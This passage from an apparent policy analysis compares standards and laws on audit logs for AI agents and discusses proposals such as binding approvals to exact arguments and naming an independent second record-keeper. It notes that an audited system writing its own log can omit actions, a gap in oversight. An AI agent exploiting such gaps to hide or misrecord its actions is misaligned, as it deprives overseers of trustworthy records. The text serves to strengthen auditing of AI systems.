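| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in September 2026 | None | Events chosen by risk | A component inside or outside the system | None |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft, July 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Left to the deployment | Seven fields, without arguments | No second writer required | Left to the deployment |
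| OWASP list | Published December 2025 | None | Includes arguments | None named | None |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft, August 2026 | None | Twelve fields, some records written before the action | Named if not the agent | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 | – | – | – | – |

Only the biometric rule comes close to passing the test, and even under that rule the system being audited writes the log. A firm could therefore comply with every other law and standard in the table and still be unable to show that a particular decision followed its policy.

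### Is a general logging duty a mistake?

Article 12's generality is reasonable because the same sentence has to cover credit models, medical devices and face recognition, and a list of log fields that suited one would be useless for another. Legislators also can't write a shop's refund threshold into a statute. The introduction to the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 adds that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the relevance of events changes over time.

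A general duty also makes later questions possible. Even the shop's incomplete refund log told the auditor which refunds to ask about.

The provider decides what to log, based on the risks of the product, before the deployer writes its policies. The deployer often has to use whatever log the product produces, and nothing in Article 12 requires anyone to check that the log contains the facts those policies depend on. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar criticism of the UK's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, saying that it recommends logging to make systems auditable without explaining how much a log proves.

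General requirements are easier to justify in a statute than in a technical standard for agents. Almost any consequential action has arguments, an applicable policy, and a component that recorded it, so a standard could require fields for all three without dictating what any policy contains.

### What standard setters could add

One of Zhao's three proposed additions is to give approval steps and other controls around a model their own versioned place in the documentation. In a comment to NIST on AI 300-1, Zhao suggested asking what decides whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. From the answer, an auditor would know which approval control to look for, but not whether it worked on a given day.

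Another change is to bind each approval to the exact arguments it covers and add those arguments to the minimum audit fields in AIMS. The draft says that interactions with a user during a task may need more specification. This change seems the easiest to justify, because an approval recorded without its arguments doesn't show what the approver agreed to, but it would not help with semantic policies.

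The last proposal is for each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and to compare the two records routinely. This would expose omissions but also create another store of personal data, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting who can see them and how long they are kept. For a small company, the second record may be one it already has, such as its bank statements.

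A regulator that did not trust the company as a whole would need more than Zhao's proposal, since the same management may control both writers. For high-stakes actions, a standard could require an outside party to hold the second record, or at least regular checkpoints of it.

Buyers can act before new standards arrive. Zhao advises them to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its appointed auditor can obtain it. The lender could put those answers into its contract, along with the record fields its policies require and a retention period long enough for complaints to arrive.
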